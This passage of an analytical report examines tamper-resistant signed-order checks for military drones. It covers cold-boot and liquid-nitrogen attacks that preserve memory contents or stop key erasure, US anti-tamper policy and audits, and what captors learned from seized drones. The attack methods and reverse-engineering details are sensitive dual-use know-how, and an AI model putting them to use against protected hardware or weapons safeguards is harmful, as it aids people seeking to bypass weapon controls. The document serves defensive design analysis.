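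Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, analysed measurements from 50 wrap-around envelopes and 115 flat covers. The envelope is about 0.3 mm thick and has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, with tracks 0.1 mm wide. The circuit measures 128 differences in capacitance (the ability to store charge) and rounds each to a fixed level. Together, the 128 values contain at most an estimated 560 bits of unpredictable information.

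Temperature also changes the measurements. Warming a cover from 20 to 60 °C shifted some of the differences by as much as 1,500 units on the circuit's scale, compared with a standard deviation of 2,241 across the covers. The device therefore needs error correction to recover the same key on a hot day. But a hole 0.3 mm wide destroys only two electrodes and removes about 80 bits, so strong error correction might also repair the damage from a drill.

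Garb and colleagues designed a code that corrects ordinary disturbances but still leaves about 100 bits of the 306-bit secret unknown to an attacker who drills a hole. Guessing those bits would take around 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. They verified the code in simulation, using a model based on the measurements. Their temperature data run from −20 to 60 °C, so Arctic drones would need tests at −40 °C. If cold only prevents the drone from computing its key, the drone should work again once it warms up, but if cold triggers a false alarm in a battery-backed enclosure, the enclosure permanently erases its keys.

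### Data that outlasts the power

Cutting the power doesn't immediately erase a memory chip, an effect called data remanence. DRAM, the main working memory in most computers, stores bits as electric charges that leak away and normally need refreshing every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Cold slows the leak. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) cites an experiment by Halderman and colleagues in which a chip cooled to −50 °C with a can of compressed air kept 99.9 per cent of its data for minutes. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) gives the time as at least one minute. Either time is long enough for an attacker to move the chip to another computer and read it.

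Designers therefore often keep keys in SRAM, a type of memory inside the processor chip. Studies disagree about how well cold SRAM keeps data after losing power. *We Can Remember It for You Wholesale* (2009) says that enough cooling can effectively stop the data from decaying, while *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* says that on-chip SRAM keeps very little after a brief power loss, even when very cold. The 2009 paper notes large differences between individual chips, so a designer should test the exact part.

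Newer attacks avoid the decay. In one called Voltboot, researchers kept a steady voltage on one of the chip's power pins, which preserved the SRAM's contents while the rest of the chip restarted. Other researchers found that ordinary use gradually imprints stored secrets on the SRAM cells, and an attacker can recover them from the state of the memory at power-on. The EP-3 review calls the overwriting of keys in the cipher machines "100 percent effective", but the tests it describes covered only the computers. Flash memory keeps its data without power, so a drone has to erase it actively.

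An attacker can also prevent the erasure from starting. In *Chypothermia*, Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) used liquid nitrogen to cool several programmable chips to about −196 °C. The clocks stopped and the sensors failed, but the secret data stayed in place. The attack also prevented key erasure in a version of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, that included a recent clock sensor. Reading the data afterwards takes specialised laboratory equipment, which the researchers say can often be rented for a few hundred dollars an hour.

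A temperature alarm would detect liquid nitrogen, but a military drone may have to operate at −40 °C, so its alarm must be set below that. Khojasteh Dana and colleagues showed that cooling within the permitted range slowed the clock sensor enough for a sudden voltage drop to stop the chip before it erased anything. They also built a sensor that heats itself to stay at its normal working temperature, and it withstood the attack.

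These attacks threaten K, V, radio keys and model weights, which are the data that make erasure worthwhile.

### Dead batteries and false alarms

A drone may lose power before the enemy finds it, because the crash tore out its battery or it lay in a field for a week. If its sensors ran on the main battery, they can't respond when someone opens the case. A small separate battery can keep the sensors running until it runs out, and an enclosure that generates the key doesn't need one. *CODIC* (2021) proposes DRAM that destroys its own contents whenever it powers up, so a captor who moves the chip to another computer finds nothing. This protects working memory but not flash.

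Batteries also run down in storage. A dead battery erases keys held in battery-backed memory, and the weapon stops working. If the keys are in flash, the weapon still works but has lost its sensors. If batteries last eight years, the owner of 10,000 stored drones has to replace 1,250 batteries a year, and either keep the memory powered during each change or reload the keys afterwards.

Rough transport, cold or a cracked case can also trigger tamper sensors when there is no attack. Petrie and Aarne require false alarms to be rare even in data centres, where conditions are far gentler. Garb and colleagues mention a commercial security module that reports tampering at any temperature below −20 °C. A drone with that setting could erase its keys on an ordinary winter night in the north.

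Suppose that each stored weapon has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, and that an alarm permanently disables it. After ten years, the expected number of disabled weapons out of 10,000 is

10,000 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰) ≈ 100.

Even if only 1 per cent of the stock is lost, the owner needs to know which weapons have failed. If a unit takes 50 drones from storage without testing them, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one is dead. The calculation also treats the alarms as independent, but a hard frost or a faulty batch of sensors could disable hundreds of weapons at once, perhaps just before the army needs them.

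Requiring two sensors to agree would make false alarms much rarer, but an attacker would then have to defeat only one of them. Battle damage needs a different rule, because a fragment that cuts the mesh in flight could trigger the erasure of software the drone is using. Nobody can drill into a drone in the air, so the gate could ignore the mesh until the drone lands or crashes. A captor would then try to feed the gate false signals that the drone was still flying.

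How much harm a false alarm does also depends on whether a depot can reload the keys. If it can, the 100 weapons return to service after some work, but a faction that seizes the depot can also restore weapons that erased their keys when the faction tampered with them. If nobody can reload the keys, the owner loses about 100 weapons to false alarms, twice the 50 that an enemy captures.

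## The US anti-tamper program and its audits

Since 1999, the US military has required its weapon programs to consider anti-tamper measures, which include protective coatings, tamper sensors and key erasure. Huber and Scott's *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* names three events that could expose a weapon's technology: sale to an ally, accidental loss, and capture by an enemy. A gate needs much of the same engineering, but the program exists to protect secrets, and a gate that holds only a verification key contains no secrets.

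### What the program protects

The Department of Defense (which now uses the name Department of War) defines anti-tamper in Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), as engineering intended to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical program information (CPI). It is meant to make it harder for others to develop countermeasures, acquire the technology, or alter a system after reverse engineering it.

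A companion Department of Defense document, Instruction 5200.39, *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), defines CPI as the parts of a capability that give US forces a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine US military superiority. These parts can be algorithms or hardware, in the weapon itself or in training or maintenance equipment.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) makes a more modest claim for anti-tamper, that it can delay or discourage exploitation but not prevent it. Delay is a reasonable goal for a technical secret because the secret loses value as it ages. For example, the protection has worked if an enemy needs eight years to copy a radar that the US replaces after six.

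### From identification to export

A program manager first decides whether the weapon contains any critical program information (CPI), which some weapons don't. According to Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a training guide, engineers break the system down as far as they can and compare its parts with set performance thresholds and with the CPI that other programs have entered in a classified database.

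The team then rates the risk to each item by three factors:

- Consequence is the military advantage the US would lose, and the time and resources it would need to regain it.
- Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will obtain the weapon through battlefield loss or export. Programs should assume the highest level, that of an exported weapon, by default.
- Threat is the interest and skill of foreign adversaries in obtaining the item, which the Defense Intelligence Agency assesses.

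A higher risk calls for stronger protection. The manager writes an anti-tamper plan that covers the CPI and its protection level, the chosen techniques, how evaluators will test them, and how any keys will be managed.

The Air Force runs the anti-tamper program for the department as its "executive agent". It writes the technical guidance, checks that similar technology gets similar protection across acquisition programs, and advises the official who approves each stage of an acquisition on whether the anti-tamper plan is adequate. Each service must have people from outside the acquisition program evaluate the finished protection. The NSA confirms that any cryptography is as strong as the required level of anti-tamper, and the Air Force confirms that a weapon with CPI meets its anti-tamper requirements before export.

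### The GAO reviews of 2004 and 2008

Two GAO reviews describe how weapon programs coped with the policy in its first decade. Both predate the current directive and instruction, so they do not describe today's program.

For the 2004 review, GAO collected data and interviewed officials from 17 programs, 12 of which reported critical technologies. It studied six programs in depth. Managers disagreed about what was critical. One listed 400 critical technologies, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. Another treated a whole system as one critical technology, and the agency identified about 15 within it. In one case, two services used the same technology but only one protected it, so an enemy could have learned about both systems from the unprotected one.

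Protection also cost money and time, as five of the programs reported:

| Program | Reported or estimated cost | Effect on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade with a protected receiver | $31 million, a 10 per cent rise in total unit cost | None given |
| Program without enough money | $56 million, 10 per cent more budget | Work waiting for separate funds |
| Program with a modified contract | $12.5 million, plus perhaps $3,372 per unit | Contributed to a six-month delay |
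| Two technologies, protected only if exported | $87 million, about half for testing | Perhaps five years to apply |
| International program | Contractor still estimating | 60 days' delay so far |

Some anti-tamper techniques damaged the equipment. In one program, a generic protective coating made the system malfunction, and a national laboratory's replacement melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a coating that worked. Another program needed a technique that was running four years late, so it relied on American personnel to keep the unit in a locked room abroad, which would not protect a weapon that an enemy had captured.

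At the time, the executive agent had two full-time staff and about $8 million a year, and no office knew which programs had applied anti-tamper protection. The budget figure is more than twenty years old, so it is a poor guide to current spending.

GAO made five recommendations. It later closed three as implemented because a July 2008 instruction had assigned the relevant duties, but assigning them does not establish that anyone carried them out well. The department never implemented the other two. It paid for a single study of how well the techniques worked instead of monitoring them continuously, and it did not prepare a business case on whether the program had enough staff and money.

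For GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), auditors interviewed officials from 14 program offices, seven of them in structured interviews. The other seven offices ran programs that were not on record as considering anti-tamper. Including them partly corrected a weakness of the first review, whose sample leaned towards programs with experience of the policy.

The Defense Department still had no formal instructions on how to apply the policy. The Navy was building a shared database of critical program information (CPI), but the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency weren't contributing to it. Intelligence reports sometimes contradicted each other about whether a foreign country could reverse engineer a technology. Four of five programs that had reached the stage of choosing techniques had trouble deciding how much protection was enough.

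GAO recommended better tools for managers and department-wide direction with common definitions. The department accepted the first recommendation but rejected the second because it was already revising its rules. GAO eventually closed both as implemented. When it closed the second, the department was still writing the promised manual, which was expected to be finished in October 2013.

The 2004 and 2008 reviews both concentrated on management, and the 2008 review did not evaluate whether any program had enough protection. Neither can therefore show how long a protected weapon would resist a skilled captor.

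### Changes after the reviews

The July 2008 instruction required the department's inspector general to inspect CPI protection periodically and publish an annual report, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting “Critical Program Information” Within DoD*. The current instruction, from 2015, lists no such duty, so it no longer requires a report that outsiders could have used as evidence.

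Also in 2015, Directive 5200.47E replaced the policy memoranda of 1999 and 2001. A 2020 amendment moved responsibility for the directive to the under secretary for research and engineering. In October 2023, conference slides from NDIA (2023), a defence industry association, set out a proposal for one central definition of CPI, almost sixteen years after GAO had asked for common definitions. The proposal would also remove the CPI label from items that no longer deserve it.

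### Why an order check needs something different

The anti-tamper process could easily miss an order check, because controlling a warhead doesn't make the check critical program information (CPI). The Defense Acquisition University guide excludes unmodified commercial parts and cryptographic solutions from CPI, and an order check could consist of little more than a commercial secure element running a published signature algorithm. Other rules might cover it, since the wider protection plan also deals with mission-critical components.

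The three risk factors are also poorly suited to assessing a domestic faction. The Department of Defense instruction defines threat as the interest and skill of foreign adversaries, so a group of American officers would not count. Exposure measures whether an adversary can obtain the weapon, but the faction would already have it. Consequence measures the loss of military advantage over other countries, which a coup might not cause.

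A missile that encrypts its targeting software and erases the key when someone opens the case could satisfy the anti-tamper program completely. If any crew can launch it without a signed order, though, those protections would do nothing to stop a faction that controls the crews. A drone whose designs and software are public would protect no secrets, but it might still stop a coup if its signed-order check is so deep in the firing circuit that bypassing it takes weeks.

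The two purposes overlap when an attacker alters a weapon. The anti-tamper definition covers a captor who reverse engineers a gate to replace its verification key, but a depot technician with the official drawings can make the same change without reverse engineering the gate.

If the gate has to restrain the Air Force, the Air Force shouldn't write the test guidance and judge the plan. People in the service would also know the techniques, the test results and how the keys are managed. A gate meant to restrain its own service needs evaluators who answer to someone else, and probably keys that the service does not manage.

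### The rule for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), comes closer to what an order check needs. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It requires designers to include anti-tamper mechanisms consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

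This rule applies whether or not the weapon contains CPI, and "unauthorized parties" need not be foreign. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the term covers officers who act without lawful orders. But the directive doesn't say what level of protection is appropriate. For this requirement, it cites a cybersecurity instruction and a system safety standard, not the anti-tamper directive.

Three senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design includes anti-tamper mechanisms and later that the developers have implemented them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't mention the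 general design rule.

The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. That update route would expose an order check in the same software to tampering, which is another reason to put the check in a separate gate.

The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which commanders can exercise through training, planning and the choice of weapon. It does not require signed orders or more than one person's approval. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

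NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* includes a statement of the department's position, which places responsibility for lawful use with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Moral and legal responsibility does belong with people, but a policy that relies on it is weakest when some of those people break the rules, which is exactly when an order check is useful. The statement also claims that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive, which is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

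### NSPM-11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a yearly review after that. One aim is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated" succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". A faction that seizes a depot would not qualify, but the text doesn't require any hardware to distinguish the faction from the lawful command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, and a commander could meet that definition with an off switch. An order check, by contrast, has to block an unauthorized action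 beforehand, even if the local commander wants it.

Another clause directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* takes this to mean that an AI company can't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. It links the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

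An order check prevents use by design, so whether it conflicts with this clause depends on who holds the keys. A contractor who holds one of the five shares can't block an order, because the other four keyholders can still approve it. If only a contractor could sign updates to the gate's verification key, it might lock the government out, which the clause appears to forbid. A strict reader might also object to a gate that needs a live link, since an enemy could jam the link, but not to one that receives its order before launch.

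The clause would not stop the government from giving a share to a judge or a member of Congress, since neither is a company or an adversary. But Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Keyholders from outside the military therefore seem unlikely under current policy, although they would be the best protection against a military faction.

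Others have tried to influence the update. In a letter to Secretary Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned of the risks of a hasty revision and asked how the department would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited human judgment over force. His office also lists the question of whether the department has assessed adversaries' attempts to cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the department agreed, the anti-tamper rule could extend to systems at headquarters, perhaps including those that prepare the orders officials sign.

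The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and by early October there appeared to be no public report that the department had issued it. The 2023 directive, including its rule on unauthorized parties, therefore appears to remain the latest public version. Some of the new policy may stay secret, because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

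## What captors learned from captured drones

GAO's reviews of the anti-tamper program couldn't show how long a protected weapon would resist a skilled captor. Captured drones provide somewhat better evidence because they show what captors do with an advanced machine once they have it. But as far as anyone has reported, none of these drones had a gate that checks signed orders, so these cases don't show how well one would resist tampering.

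A captor can reuse a drone, copy its design, or learn how to counter it. An order check is meant to prevent only reuse, but almost everything captors have shown in public is copying or countering.

### The RQ-170 in Iran

On 4 December 2011, Iran announced that it had an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone that the US Air Force operated for the CIA. The drone had come down near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres inside Iran. Iran's account changed almost at once. Some early reports said Iranian forces had shot the drone down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011). Then a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guard quoted an officer as saying that an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it.

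An unnamed Iranian engineer gave a fuller account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, then fed it false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran while its computer registered its location as its base in Afghanistan. He said the two sites differed in altitude by a few metres, which caused a hard landing that damaged the drone's underside. In television footage of the drone, banners hid the undercarriage and the left wing had a dent.

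American officials blamed a malfunction. One told Fox News that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous", and a Pentagon spokesman ruled out "hostile activity of any kind", according to ABC News' *Iran* (2012). They didn't explain how a drone that had lost contact reached the ground nearly whole. Several Western specialists thought the engineer's method plausible, but no public evidence shows which account is correct.

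An order check wouldn't have prevented the loss under either account. The engineer said his colleagues used false GPS signals to give the drone a wrong position, so they never had to break its control signals. If the drone malfunctioned instead, it could have come down without receiving any order.

Iran's claims about the drone's data are also hard to verify. In April 2012 General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, head of the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace division, said his experts had recovered part of the erased data. As proof he listed dates on which the drone had gone to California for technical work and to Kandahar in Afghanistan, and said it had flown over Osama bin Laden's compound two weeks before the raid that killed him. Iran could have learned these details in other ways. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012) reports that the Pentagon declined to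 comment and that a senior US senator suspected bluster.

Ten months later, Iranian television broadcast video that it said came from the drone, including images of the Kandahar air base. The Aviationist's *Iran releases decoded footage from captured U.S stealthy RQ-170 drone* (2013) called this the first evidence that Iran had accessed some of the stored data. If the footage is genuine, some recordings survived whatever measures the US had taken to protect them. The footage doesn't show that Iran broke any encryption, because the recordings may have been unencrypted.

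Iranian media reported in April 2012 that work had begun on a copy of the captured U.S. drone. In *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?*, Wynne put the claim to two American defence analysts. John Pike thought Iran could reproduce the airframe within months but doubted it would ever reproduce the stealth, sensors and computers. Michael Elleman expected Iranian engineers to identify the ingredients of the radar-absorbing coating but not to work out how it was made. He said they could still learn to counter the coating by testing how it reflected radar and adjusting their own radars.

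A photograph from May 2014, 29 months after the capture, shows Iran's supreme leader sitting beside the captured drone and an Iranian copy. According to C4ISRNET's *Israel Air Force says seized Iranian drone is a knockoff*, Iran released video that year of a copy called the Shahed 171 in flight. The captured aircraft was a reconnaissance drone, but in 2016 Iran showed a propeller-driven version, the Saeqeh, with four laser-guided munitions.

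On 10 February 2018, an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israel from Syria by way of Jordan. The Israeli Air Force's chief of staff called it a copy of the RQ-170 and identified it as a Shahed 171. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone specialist, doubted the identification because the video showed no hot exhaust from a jet engine. A military spokesman also called it a copy but couldn't confirm that it was a Saeqeh, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in the University of Plymouth's *The Drone Shot Down by Israel Was an Iranian Copy* (2018). Israel Hayom's *IDF* (2018) reports the Israeli military's statement, two months later, that the drone had been armed and sent to attack.

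Israeli officers said they had followed the drone since take-off. This suggests that Iran copied the shape better than the stealth, though Israel may have had intelligence about the flight besides radar.

Other Iranian drones look American. *How Iran's American-style drones compare to US models* (Tollast, 2025) describes the Shahed 149 as almost identical to the US Reaper. This resemblance is weak evidence that engineers took apart a captured Reaper, because they could have copied its shape from photographs.

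### From the Shahed to the Geran and LUCAS

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian drone that flies to its target and explodes. Russia builds its own versions, called Gerans. 1News' *The irony of the US repurposing Iranian drone tech to attack Iran* (2026) explains that Iran supplied Russia with both the drones and the technology to make them, so Russia didn't get the design by capture. Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities with the Iranian drones in autumn 2022, and the first Russian-made Gerans appeared by the following summer. That interval shows how fast a country can start production with the designer's help, which a captor doesn't have.

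An American official told TWZ that the U.S. military had obtained a Shahed and reverse-engineered it (*U.S. Military Has Used Long Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*). The result was LUCAS, an attack drone from the Arizona company SpektreWorks. FlightGlobal relays a report that Ukrainian forces had recovered the original Shahed.

SpektreWorks also makes the FLM 136, a Shahed replica used as a target for training air-defence crews. Parsch (2025), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, thinks LUCAS is most likely an armed version of this target. The Americans therefore seem to have practised defending against the captured design before they used it as a weapon.

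It isn't clear how long it took to copy the Iranian drone. SOAA's *The Rise of America’s LUCAS Drone* gives 18 months "from concept to development", while two defence writers quoted in Sandboxx's *US embraces shanzhai with copycat Iranian drone* say less than a year. Neither figure counts from the drone's capture, which US officials place several years earlier. SpektreWorks unveiled LUCAS in July 2025. The first squadron was in place by December, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025).

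At a briefing in March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said the Americans had captured a Shahed drone and "pulled the guts out" before sending it home (Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper*, 2026). LUCAS, the American drone based on it, keeps the Shahed's outline but has American communications, including links between drones and apparently a satellite antenna. If the captured Shahed had contained an order check, the engineers could have thrown it away with the other electronics.

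LUCAS was soon at risk of the same treatment. Militarnyi's *LUCAS* reports that US Central Command announced the drone's first confirmed use in combat on 28 February 2026, and that by 2 March a video showed one lying in the Iraqi desert. A conflict-tracking social media account described it as almost entirely intact. An image catalogued by OSMP (2026), an online archive of munitions photographs, shows the antenna still connected by its cable. In July an unverified report in METIS's *UAV event in Iran, Islamic Republic of on Sat 18th July 2026* (2026) claimed that Iranian fishermen had pulled another from the Strait of Hormuz.

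### The S-70 in Ukraine

On 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter chased and shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik drone over Ukrainian territory, as Tirpak reported in *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine* (2024). The Okhotnik is a large stealth combat drone that can fly alongside a crewed fighter. Russian forces had reportedly lost control of it, perhaps because of Ukrainian jamming. Many accounts identify the fighter as an Su-57, but Jennings notes in *Ukraine conflict* that the video isn't clear enough to confirm this.

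The Russian drone's wreckage fell near Kostiantynivka, about 16 kilometres from the front line. Russia then fired an Iskander ballistic missile at the crash site, the second missile it used to keep the drone's contents from Ukraine. Videos suggest that Ukrainian soldiers had already removed the main components, according to The Independent.

About a month later, HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, published an analysis of the wreckage. Glavnoe's *The downed Russian “Okhotnik” UAV is almost entirely made of Western electronics* (2024) lists chips from Texas Instruments, Infineon, STMicroelectronics and other makers. An unnamed Ukrainian defence expert quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* compared the drone to a glider with basic controls, and early assessments found no sign of its advertised stealth materials or advanced AI. Those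 judgments came from Russia's enemy soon after the crash, and features can be hard to find in a drone that a missile has broken apart. No public report of a Ukrainian copy appears to exist.

### Inside a Ukrainian workshop

In October 2026, The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* described a visit to a defence ministry institution that dismantles Russian weapons. The ministry allowed the visit on condition that the newspaper not name the institution or its staff.

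The researchers first identify a drone and record its basic features. They then take it apart to map its internal systems, trace the components to their makers, and work out what each part contributes to the flight. They also judge how far Russia has developed a new feature. An improvised part attached afterwards suggests an experiment, while an airframe built to carry the part suggests regular production. One early Geran had a Canon camera in its original casing with the settings glued in place. A few months later, the researchers found a Sony camera that Russian engineers had removed from its casing.

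The researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop. Russia can introduce another modification after two or three months, so it can make one to three further changes before the countermeasure is ready. Fully reconstructing a technology can take months or years, and some electronic components are nearly impossible to understand without confidential information that manufacturers often refuse to share.

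These are the researchers' own estimates for defeating a weapon in flight, so they can't be used for F, the effort of finding a way past a gate. But they show that a state at war will spend months studying wreckage, even when it is short of people and equipment.

Captured drones can also give early warning. In 2025 the institution received an intact Geran-3, a jet-powered model that had run out of fuel and landed in sand without exploding. It carried a camera and a mesh modem, a radio that lets drones relay video and commands through one another. The researchers couldn't tell from one drone whether Russia would use this equipment widely. By summer 2026, jet-powered drones were attacking Kyiv every day.

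The captors' newest find was a small sensor that may let a drone navigate by the Earth's magnetic field when satellite navigation is jammed. They had not yet confirmed its purpose.

In autumn 2026 another nearly intact drone landed in a Ukrainian field, this one a K5-K, a smaller variant of the jet-powered Geran-5. UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5 were manufactured* summarises HUR's findings. The drone was four metres long and had a 90-kilogram thermobaric warhead. It contained 93 foreign electronic components, 52 of them from American companies.

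The K5-K also had a system that compares its camera view with reference images stored on board, so the drone can follow a route without satellite navigation. Anyone who read those images could probably reconstruct the route. HUR's published findings cover only the hardware. Encrypting the images and erasing the key on landing would protect them.

HUR found the K5-K's electronics identical to those in the latest Geran-4. Rozouvan's *Ukraine's defence intelligence reveals Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 OWA UAV components* reports that HUR had already published a breakdown of that model's components in May. The standard Geran-5 also shares most of its modules with other Gerans, according to ArmyInform's *Intelligence reveals characteristics and component base of Russia’s new Geran-5 UAV* (2026). Shared modules make production easier, but they also let a captor apply what it learns from one model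 to others. If an army fitted the same gate to several kinds of drone, an enemy would pay F only once for all of them.

Someone had removed or hidden the markings on several kinds of chip, including Texas Instruments signal processors and Murata motion sensors in the K5-K. The Ukrainians think Russia does this to conceal how it gets Western parts despite sanctions. One researcher said that the chips can still be identified, but this takes an investigation with specialised equipment instead of a glance at a label. A gate's designer could use the same trick to delay an enemy who wants to buy copies of the chip and practise on them, though only until the enemy identified a single specimen.

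### Claims from the captors

In January 2025 a technician from Russia's 1430th regiment told the state news agency RIA Novosti that his unit had extracted firmware from Ukrainian drones in the field. According to Lenta.ru, he said the firmware had a common base with various modifications, and that his unit could now predict how it would develop. These claims come from one side in the war, and Lenta.ru's report includes no evidence for them.

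The claim is plausible, because many small drones have little protection against someone reading their memory. Even if it is true, the regiment couldn't use the copied firmware to forge signed orders, though it might find a programming error to exploit by radio.

Since Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, its Revolutionary Guard has said that it brought down seven American MQM-170C drones and seized several almost intact by electronic warfare. Voice of Vienna's *Tehran Claims Catch of Seven US Drones Without Firing a Missile* notes that nobody has independently verified this. Sputnik's *Iran Uses Captured US Weapons as Sample for Own Developments* (2026) reports that in November an adviser to the Guard's aerospace commander said Iranian engineers were reverse-engineering captured American equipment and adapting it to Iran's needs. Sputnik is Russian state media,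 and the adviser gave no details that outsiders could check.

The US has confirmed one loss, an underwater drone that malfunctioned near the Strait of Hormuz in September 2026. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* identifies it from its shape and labels as a Dive-LD, which the American company Anduril designed to operate on its own for days. Iran and the US each had an obvious reason for how they described the drone. Iran said it had the latest technology, while a Pentagon spokesperson called it an older model with no classified sonar or radar, according to The Jerusalem Post.

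In Arab News' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, expects Iran to be able to copy the drone's mechanical parts but says its software has built-in defences. In 2022, the US Navy sent a ship and a helicopter when an Iranian vessel tried to tow away an American surface drone, but an owner can recover a drone this way only if it has forces nearby.

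Publicity distorts all this evidence, so these cases cannot be used to calculate how often captors succeed. A captor who gets into a drone can show it on television, but one who ruins the electronics while trying has nothing to show. The most useful discoveries may also stay secret, because an enemy who hears of them will change the weapon. Ukrainian prosecutors told The Kyiv Independent that investigators had identified more than 16,000 foreign components in Russian weapons, while HUR had published about 6,300.

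### What an order check would have changed

| Captured machine | Reuse of the unit | Copy | Help in countering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-170 | None reported | Displayed after 29 months; armed version in 2016 | Could be used to test radars |
| Shahed-136, in American hands | None reported | LUCAS; time since capture unknown | Replica used for air-defence training |
| S-70 | None reported | None reported | Components identified |
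| Geran-3 and K5-K | None reported | None reported | Warning of new features; components identified |
| Dive-LD | None reported | Analysts expect an attempt | None reported |

The lack of reported reuse doesn't show that locks work. A captor with a single RQ-170 gains more by dismantling it than by flying it, and a damaged attack drone may be unable to take off again. The table also overrepresents rare or politically embarrassing machines. Soldiers who repair a captured quadcopter and use it against the enemy have little reason to announce it, yet an order check would matter most for such ordinary, working weapons. A domestic faction with a depot full of them would have no interest in copying them, and none of the cases in the table resembles that situation.

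An order check would not have prevented any of the copying, because a captor can leave the check out of its copy or install a new one with its own verification key. The check also would not have hidden the Geran's jet engine or mesh modem, which researchers could see by looking inside. A captor could still have reused the K5-K's warhead with another fuze.

Measures that protect secrets could have helped more. Analysts who studied the RQ-170 and the Dive-LD thought that shapes and mechanical parts were easier to copy than electronics or software, and the Ukrainian researchers struggle most with undocumented chips. This modestly supports the design that withholds targeting software until a signed order supplies the key, since the evidence is expert opinion and what captors say they find difficult.

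An order check could leave captors with better-preserved drones to study. The Geran-3, the K5-K and the LUCAS in Iraq were valuable because they came down without exploding. If the check rejects an order in flight, or the order expires on the way, the drone may land with everything inside it intact.

The owner could give such a drone a self-destruct circuit, but if the circuit can fire the warhead without a signed order, a captor or faction can use it to bypass the gate. Requiring an order for self-destruction would make the drone depend on a radio link again. A small separate charge could destroy the electronics without giving anyone a way to fire the warhead, and it wouldn't depend on a trained crew, as destroying the EP-3's equipment did. But it would endanger anyone who found the drone, and it would leave the airframe and engine intact, which are the easiest parts for captors to copy.

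## The cost of protection on cheap drones

A gate adds cost, production time and some risk of failure to every weapon that carries one. On a large missile the extra cost is small, but on a small attack drone it has to be weighed against building more drones.

### Prices and production in 2026

The cheapest armed drones are first-person-view (FPV) quadcopters, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera. One Ukrainian model costs $400 (Chiu, *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, 2026). Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones this year (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). His figure is not an official total, but the defence ministry reports that FPV contracts in 2026 are already 54 per cent above the figure for all of 2025 (UA.News, *The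 Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%*, 2026).

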